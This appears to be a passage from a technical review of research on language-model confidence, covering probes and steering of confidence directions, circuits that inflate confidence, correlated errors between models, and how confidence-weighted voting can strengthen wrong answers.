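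The plan failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every question with a low target. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model learned to output 95% every time.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. The model now stated 5% confidence for about half of its answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for nearly all the rest, of which 77% were right. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain came from the targets rather than from practice with the format. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points. He treats the result as exploratory because he dropped the filter only after the preregistered version had failed. The result also comes from a single training run on one small model.

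Cacioli's targets are based on the share of samples that are correct, which takes an answer key to calculate, although he describes them as self-consistency. If the model named Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, its self-consistency would be 100%, but the target would be 5%. The "self-consistency" score he compares with the trained model has an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 because it is also calculated using the answer key.

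The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to state which questions it usually gets right. It doesn't show that a model can learn to report agreement among its own answers, though the model might rely partly on recognizing questions on which its answers vary. Ten wrong samples may all be different or all the same, and Cacioli doesn't report how often each occurs. Later studies of voting have also trained models on correctness, but such training can't show what a model's confidence tracked before the training.

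### What probes and steering measure

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train on these activations to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. Steering means adding chosen numbers to the activations while the language model runs, to see how its output changes.

Probes often find information about correctness that a model's stated confidence lacks. In the untrained Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli's main probe had an AUROC of 0.805 for correctness, compared with 0.554 for verbalized confidence on the same questions. The poor results for verbalized confidence therefore don't mean that the model lacked better information.

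A list of activations defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe finds a direction in that space along which the quantity it predicts increases. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### The later decision inside Gemma

Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations immediately after its answer, before it had seen the prompt about abstaining. One predicted whether the answer was right, and the other whether the model would later withdraw it. At their best layers, the probes had AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.94, respectively. Before the model had an answer, the figures were 0.53 and 0.68, so most of the information about whether it would withdraw the answer appeared only once it had one. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity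 −0.01).

The information about the later decision was also nearly binary. The activations fell into two clusters along the decision probe's direction, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the answers, similar to the 15.3% that the model later withdrew.

The decision was easier to predict than the truth, which isn't surprising. Gemma makes the decision from the same question and answer, with no randomness in its sampling, while whether the answer is right depends on facts that Gemma may not have. A model that honestly estimated correctness and applied a cutoff would also have activations that predict its decision better than they predict the truth. The right angle between the two directions is harder to explain this way, because a model that based its decision on good evidence of correctness should show some overlap between them.

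Steering tests whether such a direction affects the model's behavior. Kumaran took the average activations for 100 high-confidence answers and subtracted the average for 100 low-confidence ones. He computed a second direction the same way for token-probability confidence, then removed from the first direction whatever it shared with the second. He added the remainder to Gemma's activations just before it committed to an answer or abstained. Steering toward low confidence made Gemma abstain more often, while steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma rarely abstained without steering.

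This shows that activations associated with verbalized confidence causally affect the later decision. Kumaran claims only that the stated figure and the decision draw on the same internal state, not that the figure causes the decision. The result doesn't show whether that state is readiness to commit or the model's estimate that its answer is right, because lowering either should make the model abstain. Steering along the direction specific to token probabilities also changed the abstention rate. He ran the test on only one model because the verbalized-confidence and token-probability directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

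### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar separation in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of probes to predict accuracy, the share of 50 samples in which a model answered the question correctly. They trained another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. Both sets of probes worked, but the directions they found were nearly orthogonal. In the Qwen model they examined most closely, the cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

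Two random directions in a space this large would also have near-zero similarity. Nor does near-zero similarity prove that confidence and accuracy are unrelated, because a probe finds only one of many directions that may predict the same thing. Miao and Ungar therefore compared ten directions for confidence with ten for accuracy, and the two sets were about as far apart as random ones. The result was less clear-cut when they used the difference between average activations for high and low confidence, and likewise for accuracy. With that method, the similarity reached +0.26.

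That figure came from prompts that asked only for a confidence rating. With prompts that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were closer to opposite. Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of success. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. No reasoning had taken place, so the reversal must come from the change of instructions.

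Steering along the confidence direction changed the stated confidence steadily and predictably. On math problems, Llama's mean confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with strong positive steering. To correct the models' confidence, Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question, then steered just enough to bring the stated confidence to that level. Calibration error on math problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral.

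These results count against the view that verbalized confidence is a direct report of the model's own information about correctness, but they don't show what it reflects instead. The accuracy probe may partly detect self-consistency, because when a model answers a question correctly in all 50 samples, its samples also agree. The probe also gives only one estimate per question, so it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

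### Circuits that raise confidence

A circuit is a small part of a model's network that produces a particular behavior. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (April 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues looked for circuits that raise confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their method resembles the supplied-answer experiment. When a model had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with the right one, kept the rest of the prompt the same, and compared how strongly the model favored high confidence figures over low ones before and after the change.

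Swapping in the right answer sometimes raised confidence, sometimes made little difference, and sometimes lowered it sharply, which meant the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit using only the cases where confidence fell, then traced which connections carried the difference. About 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the difference, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence figures in those cases.

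Zhao and colleagues found much the same circuit components for three different question sets. The circuit would probably vary more between sets if confidence came from the model's knowledge of a subject. They also report that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is right. They suggest that the circuit gives the model high confidence by default.

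Weakening the circuit greatly improved calibration on all answers to one set of factual questions, including answers outside the group used to find the circuit. Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111. But a model can also lower its calibration error by stating a similar, lower confidence for every answer. For Llama, the most drastic intervention gave a lower calibration error than a gentler one (0.018 against 0.063) but a worse Brier score (0.161 against 0.146), as one would expect if it had also erased useful differences in confidence between answers. Zhao and colleagues judged the interventions by calibration error, Brier score and reliability diagrams, none of which separately measures how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

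The circuit is evidence against correctness as the source of inflated confidence, and its response to the committed answer fits the commitment account. However, the search began with cases in which a model preferred its own mistake, so it was bound to find components that behave this way. The search also can't show whether an answer's popularity matters. To test that, a researcher could replace a model's answer with a different wrong answer, either one that many models give or one that few give, and compare the circuit's responses to the two.

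## Whether agreement between models is a sign of correctness

If a model's confidence predicted agreement instead of correctness, it would still be useful wherever common answers are usually right. Its usefulness would depend on how often models agree on a wrong answer, which researchers have measured for repeated samples from one model and for answers from different models.

### Repeated answers from one model

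In July 2026, Ding published an analysis of a course assignment in which 53 people drew 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The rest came from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Each person asked a model the same question 50 times. Ding checked whether the most common answer was right more often when self-consistency was higher.

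The rank correlation between self-consistency and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 over 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set. For every model and prompt, the correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA, probably because wrong answers are less likely to match when there are a thousand possible answers instead of four.

These are the GPQA results. The last column is calculated from Ding's other figures.

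| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong, agreement at least 80% | Majority wrong, agreement below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other the most, but 48% of its high-agreement answers were still wrong. The model was also no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. Ding suggests that later stages of training may make a model's answers more consistent without making them more likely to be right, but he didn't test this.

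Many of these errors recurred across participants. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who tried GPT-4.1 found it confidently wrong, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were right. The participants wrote their own prompts, so one badly worded prompt can't explain this. But on average only two or three people tried each question with a given model, and Ding notes that a few questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

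Self-consistency was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the same samples, stopping once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason before answering unless asked to, so the results may not hold for models trained to reason. The participants also didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82), and the majority answer was right 48% of the time for both. The difference between the two models in how well self-consistency predicted correctness was too small to distinguish from chance.

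### Agreement on a letter

Ding tested whether samples agree because the model favors an option's position by giving GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The majority answer stayed the same in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content, while an unbiased model would choose it about 25% of the time.

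If a model answers a multiple-choice question fifty times with the options in the same order, its answers can agree more than its knowledge justifies. Shuffling the options each time can reduce this problem.

Shuffling also reduced GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, which is harder to explain. The correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order, so a preference for certain letters shouldn't lower accuracy when the order is random. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only 48 questions, or to a mistake in matching the shuffled letters to the answer key.

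### The same wrong answer from different models

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. He estimated how often two models would choose the same wrong option by chance, given each model's overall preference for certain letters.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
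| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus could be due to chance. The samples were also highly consistent on these shared errors, so a user who saw a high score from either company's model would have had no sign of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer on questions both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. Leaving out the other questions is a simple way to correct for accuracy, because two good models agree on many questions just by being right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of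 the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but some apparently unrelated models also gave nearly identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement linking the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which includes right answers and the probability a model gives each option. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then

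(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose two models each give the right one of four options a probability of 60% on average. Their expected agreement is

0.60 × 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.40) / 3 = 0.413.

If their observed agreement is 0.60, CAPA is 0.32. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Models also share errors on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on a question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when measured with methods less affected by extreme values. The models' estimates therefore tended to be too high or too low on the same questions.

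### Do stronger models share more errors?

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to about 74%. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They found that error similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy.

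This doesn't mean that agreement between stronger models is a worse sign of correctness. Kim and colleagues measure how often models agree when both are wrong, whereas a user who sees two models agree needs to know how often they are right. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this example with 100 questions:

| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 80 |
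| Both wrong, same answer | 20 | 7 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 3 |
| Only one right | 20 | 10 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 50% | 70% |
| Right when they agree | 67% | 92% |

The stronger pair shares a larger proportion of its joint errors but makes far fewer of them, so its agreement is more trustworthy. The remaining errors are harder to catch by comparing the two models because most of them are shared.

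Shared errors also matter when a researcher uses one model's answers to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

### Hard questions and tempting options

Some of the measured similarity may arise because some questions are easier than others. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 easy questions out of 100 and choose wrong options at random on the rest. With four options per question, they would agree on about 73 questions and have a CAPA of 0.55, although they share no misconception. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain much of the relationship between similarity and accuracy.

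In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested the role of difficulty more directly on the data Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated each model's ability and a difficulty for every answer option, which also accounts for wrong options that most models tend to choose. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same misconception, the question is counted as hard and the method detects no excess correlation. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the excess correlation almost vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell from the first leaderboard's data whether its models are unusually alike. On the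 second leaderboard, they found clusters that matched the models' origins rather than their skills, which is better evidence of shared errors.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten question sets. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match by chance. Pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than this, with an average excess of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction accounts for tempting wrong options but not for question difficulty, so two models that fail on the same hard questions can still show an excess.

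Tieman and Markou also looked for pairs of models that share fewer errors. Choosing models whose answers to open-ended prompts differed in meaning did not help. Choosing models that arrange their text differently worked better. The average excess was 0.167 for the pairs most similar on this measure and 0.086 for the least similar.

Models may agree on a wrong answer because it is plausible or because they learned the same error from the same text, and both are equally misleading to someone deciding whether to trust the answer. The cause matters more for finding a remedy, since a model with different training may not share the learned error but could easily choose the plausible wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' test with random strings showed that models can also agree without any shared knowledge.

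### Where agreement works well, and faulty answer keys

Agreement between different models is a better sign of correctness in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a panel of models from four companies gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the questions in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on none of 60 AIME questions. When the panel chose among 12 solutions by one of its models, Qwen3-235B, its choice was right on 56.7% of the 30 AIME questions from 2024, compared with 36.7% for Qwen3's own most common answer. On such problems, repeated samples from one model often contain the same mistake, which other models tend not to make.

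All the models in the panel gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The panel's most common answer was right on 45.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, so at least 24% of its unanimous answers there must have been wrong.

These scores are suspiciously low, though. The panel was right on only 36.9% of the GPQA questions, while one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 63% by majority vote on the 48 GPQA questions that Ding used. The difference may come from the prompts or the choice of questions. But if the grading program rejected some correct answers, it would have counted any unanimous ones among them as shared errors.

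A faulty answer key has the same effect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked for MMLU-Pro questions on which the answer key marked all 37 models wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. A study that doesn't check for such errors will exaggerate how often models share mistakes.

When the answers are judgments, it can be less clear what counts as correct. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on three models that classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. It measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when two sets of labels match completely. The models agreed more with one another (kappas of 0.76 to 0.78) than with labels that human experts had settled on together (0.52 to 0.60). Combining the models' labels gave a kappa of 0.57 with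 the experts' labels, no better than the best single model.

### Agreement compared with verbalized confidence

Agreement may be a better sign of correctness than a model's stated confidence, even if it is imperfect. Ding compared self-consistency with verbalized confidence for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Their rank correlations with whether the majority answer was correct were 0.31 and 0.21, respectively. These estimates are too uncertain to show which measure was better, and Ding could read the stated confidence for only 39 of the GPQA questions and three of 50 AIME questions.

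Two studies from autumn 2026 made larger or more careful comparisons and appear to disagree. In the October comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, self-consistency had twice the resolution of verbalized confidence. It also had the best Brier score of three measures, at 0.147, followed by a probe of the models' activations at 0.152 and verbalized confidence at 0.171.

The Brier score can be split into parts that show where the advantage came from:

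Brier score ≈ calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Here the calibration error is a squared error, not the ECE. The uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. With 28% of the answers right, it is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.202, which is also the maximum resolution. The sum is 0.008 − 0.064 + 0.202 = 0.146 for agreement and 0.002 − 0.032 + 0.202 = 0.172 for verbalized confidence. Agreement's higher resolution more than made up for its worse calibration, though that resolution was still less than a third of the maximum.

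In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found errors that agreement between a model's own samples couldn't catch. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, dropped one with a disputed answer, and drew three more samples for each of the rest. DeepSeek made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. The same happened with two of Sonnet's eight errors.

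Both findings can be true, because agreement can be the better signal on average and still miss shared mistakes. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and each measure is either high or low:

| | High for right answers | High for wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.76 |
| Verbalized confidence | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 0.65 |

Overall, agreement distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence does. But ten wrong answers have the same high agreement as most of the right ones, so no agreement cutoff can separate them. Verbalized confidence might be low for some of those ten, in which case it would help identify them.

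The two studies disagree about which signal is better on average. In Meyer and colleagues' study, verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement had 0.765 and 0.790. Averaging the two signals gave no reliable improvement.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Ghosh and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, whose stated confidence varied little, and drew ten samples per question. Meyer and colleagues drew only three extra samples, so agreement could take only four values. They also counted a sample as agreeing only if its wording matched under their grading rule, which had wrongly rejected seven correct answers before they checked by hand. Some samples that gave the same answer in different words may have counted as disagreement. Both of their models were right more than 90% of the time, so each AUROC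 depends on only eight or nine errors.

Meyer and colleagues also tested smaller changes to the wording of the confidence question. They kept each answer fixed and asked about its correctness in three ways, one of which was to ask for the probability that it was wrong. The alternative wordings changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a system accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, rewording the question alone would have reversed its decision on 4% to 9% of answers. These changes are much smaller than the differences between formats that Ghosh and colleagues found in small models, but they would matter to anyone using a fixed cutoff.

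The AUROCs reported by Meyer and colleagues also provide some evidence that verbalized confidence doesn't simply report self-consistency. DeepSeek's nine errors and 90 right answers form 810 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.956 means that the wrong answer had higher confidence in the equivalent of about 36 of them. Even if all 36 involved the four errors that DeepSeek repeated in every extra sample, the right answer would still have had higher confidence in about 90% of the pairs with those errors. For Sonnet's two such errors, the same calculation gives at least 75%. So both models stated relatively low confidence in wrong answers that they gave every time, when a measure of self-consistency would have been high.

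Ghosh and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between stated confidence and agreement among a model's samples, but the small models stated nearly the same confidence every time, so a correlation could hardly have appeared. Six errors are also too few to settle the matter, and the answers in each pair are to different questions. DeepSeek's and Sonnet's stated confidence may have reflected how hard those six questions were rather than whether their particular answers were wrong.

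## How confidence-weighted voting can strengthen a wrong answer

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance p of choosing the right answer, and the votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a modern version in which p is above one half and the number of voters is odd. The chance of a correct majority then rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

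If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

The relevant p is the chance of a right answer to the individual question, not the average over a test. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on each of 80 questions and 30% of the time on each of 20 others. With enough samples per question, the majority will almost always be right on the 80 questions and wrong on the 20. Voting therefore raises average accuracy from 70% to about 80%, but it also raises the error rate on the 20 questions from 70% to nearly 100%.

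### The best weights when accuracy is known

If some voters are more accurate than others, their votes should count for more. The best rule, which Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit to Nitzan and Paroush, gives each voter the weight

log(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. The answer with the larger total wins.

Suppose a voter who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two who are right 60% of the time say no. If yes is correct, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If no is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Yes is four times as likely, provided both answers were equally likely beforehand. Dividing the first voter's odds of 9 by the other two voters' odds of 1.5 each gives the same ratio. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, which makes this a weighted vote where each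 voter's weight is the logarithm of their odds.

With these weights, one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters but not six. A voter who guesses at random has zero weight, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* points out that other weights are just as good if they always pick the same winner. With these three voters, any weights that give the 90% voter more than the other two combined would work.

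Weights proportional to accuracy fail this test. The 90% voter would have a weight of 0.9 and the other two a combined weight of 1.2, so the less likely answer would win.

### Why verbalized confidence doesn't fit the rule

The rule requires independent votes and a known accuracy for each voter. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* replaces known accuracy with stated confidence, which it assumes equals the probability of being correct. Verbalized confidence often differs from that probability. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for most of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. A confidence of 100 has infinite log-odds, so one such answer would outweigh any number of answers at 99, even though 79% accuracy justifies slightly less weight than a stated confidence of 80 would get.

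Estimating accuracy from past answers leads to a similar problem, because a voter who has been right three times out of three would also get infinite weight. For short track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyze a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, but a group using it can't take full advantage of one voter who is far better than the rest.

The log-odds rule also fails when confidence follows agreement, because that confidence may only repeat information already in the votes. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a related case in which judges estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with them. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A judge who is right 80% of the time will agree with the expert 74% of the time, and a judge who is right 30% of the time will agree only 34% of the time. If the second judge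 took 34% to be the expert's accuracy, the log-odds rule would count the expert's votes against the answers they supported.

### How weighting changes the share of a wrong answer

Most confidence-weighted votes simply add up the confidence stated for each answer. Suppose there are two answers and a share s of the voters choose the wrong one, with mean confidence w. The remaining share, 1 − s, choose the right one, with mean confidence r. The wrong answer's share of the weighted vote is

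sw / (sw + (1 − s)r).

This is greater than s when w is greater than the denominator, sw + (1 − s)r, which is the mean confidence of all voters. That happens exactly when w is greater than r. Weighting therefore strengthens a wrong answer whenever the voters who give it are more confident on average than those who give the right one. The wrong answer wins if sw is greater than (1 − s)r.

Small differences in confidence have little effect on a weighted vote. In Koriat's matched comparison, people were 4.8 points more confident in popular wrong answers than in unpopular right ones. If 70% of voters chose the wrong answer with a confidence of 70, and the rest chose the right one with a confidence of 65.2, weighting would raise the wrong answer's share only from 70% to 71.5%.

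These three invented votes show what larger differences can do:

| Right voters | Their confidence | Wrong voters | Their confidence | Wrong answer's weighted share | Effect on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 69% | Still wrong |
| 55 | 60 | 45 | 90 | 55% | Changes from right to wrong |
| 45 | 90 | 55 | 60 | 45% | Changes from wrong to right |

### When confidence equals popularity

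In the top row of the table, each voter's confidence equals the percentage of voters who gave the same answer. The wrong answer gets 60 × 60 = 3,600 points and the right one gets 40 × 40 = 1,600, so the wrong answer's share rises from 60% of the votes to 69% of the points. The same calculation raises a 51% share to 52%, 70% to 84% and 90% to 99%.

If verbalized confidence were proportional to an answer's actual popularity, weighting votes by confidence would never change which answer wins. Each answer's total would be proportional to the square of its vote share, and the largest share always has the largest square, even with three or more answers. A confidence-weighted vote would therefore be right exactly as often as a plain vote.

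Weighting by popularity could still mislead someone who reads the vote share as a sign of reliability. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how reliable a split vote is when the advisers are independent and equally accurate. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Only the margin matters, so a 6 to 4 majority is also right 84.5% of the time, compared with 96.7% for 7 to 3. Weighting by popularity makes a 6 to 4 vote look almost like 7 to 3 without adding any evidence.

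### When a confident minority wins

In the second row of the table, 55 voters give the right answer with a confidence of 60, for a weighted total of 33.0 (55 × 0.60). The other 45 give the wrong answer with a confidence of 90, for a total of 40.5 (45 × 0.90). Weighting therefore makes the wrong answer win, although the right answer would have won a plain vote.

A wrong minority can defeat a right majority when voters' confidence follows how many others they expect to agree with them, because those expectations may be wrong. This can't happen when confidence follows an answer's actual popularity. People who know that a mistake is common may expect to be outnumbered, as did those in the survey by Prelec and colleagues who knew that Philadelphia isn't the capital of Pennsylvania. People who make the mistake may expect nearly everyone to agree. If each group stated its expected agreement as its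 confidence, the wrong answer could receive more total weight despite having fewer votes.

The third row keeps the same votes and confidence figures and changes only which answer is right, so weighting now corrects the majority. The votes and confidence figures alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Log-odds weights make the outcome depend even more on confidence. With proportional weights, voters with 90% confidence defeat those with 60% if they make up more than 40% of the group. With log-odds weights, they need only about 16%. This helps when stated confidence is accurate, because a few voters who know the answer can overrule many who are nearly guessing. But when confidence is inaccurate, a small group with the same misconception can overrule a large majority.

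### Calibrated confidence can be useless for voting

Weighting can help only if right answers get more confidence than wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its stated confidence is 95% for every answer to an easy question and 5% for every answer to a hard one. This confidence is perfectly calibrated and separates right from wrong answers very well across the whole test. But all answers to the same question have the same confidence, so w equals r and weighting changes nothing.

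Badly calibrated confidence can still be very useful in a vote. For example, a model might be usually right but state 20% confidence for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one. Its confidence would be too low, but each right answer would count twice as much as a wrong one. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate the effect of this two-to-one weighting when a model gives the right one of two answers 60% of the time. A plain majority needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, while the weighted vote needs fewer than 10. By the formula above, the right answer would win with this weighting even on questions the model usually gets wrong, as long as fewer than two thirds of its answers are wrong.

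To measure this ability, Taubenfeld and colleagues take every pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same question and count how often the right one has higher confidence. They call the result within-question discrimination. They compared four confidence scores over nine models and four sets of questions, adjusting each score for calibration before computing its ECE:

| Confidence score | ECE | Within-question discrimination |
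|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Token probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The confidence score with the lowest calibration error was the worst at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. It also helped least in Taubenfeld and colleagues' weighted votes. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, helped most.

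Average within-question discrimination can still be high when confidence fails on the questions that most people get wrong. In the earlier example with the planets, each person's confidence equals the popularity of their answer, and most people are right on nine questions and wrong on the tenth. The right answer has higher confidence in all 144 pairs of right and wrong answers from the nine questions and in none of the 21 pairs from the tenth. Within-question discrimination is therefore 87%, but weighting votes by confidence doesn't change the winning answer to any question.

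Confidence-weighted voting corrects a majority's error only if the right answers have enough extra confidence to overcome the majority's lead. If 70% of answers are wrong, the right ones need more than 2.3 times as much confidence on average. This is impossible when the wrong answers have an average confidence of 90 on a scale that ends at 100.

### Correlated votes and shared bias

Models often make the same mistakes, so their votes contain less information than the same number of independent votes. Researchers describe the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If every pair of n votes has the same correlation c, the effective number of voters is

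n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average has the same variance as the average of n correlated votes, as Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) explain in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. This effective number is n when the votes are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. For 125 votes with a correlation of 0.3, it is 125 / 38.2, or about 3.3.

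Adding voters hardly helps after that, because the effective number can't exceed 1/c, which is also about 3.3. This limit applies only if the correlation stays the same as the group grows, so adding voters with different kinds of errors could raise the limit. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

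In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Unanimous verdicts matched the most common label from 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

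Giving the more accurate judges greater weight barely helped. The established methods that Kohli tried, some of which used the correct labels, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which questions that judge gets wrong. Weighting by confidence could in principle do better because confidence can vary from question to question.

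The effective number measures only how much chance affects the vote, so it can make a group sound more reliable than it is. In the earlier example, a model was right 80% of the time on 80 questions and 30% of the time on 20. Across all 100 questions, the correlation between its samples is about 0.19, so the effective number approaches 5.25 as samples are added. Five independent voters with the model's average accuracy of 70% would have a correct majority on 84% of questions, but the model's majority vote never reaches 81%, however many samples it includes.

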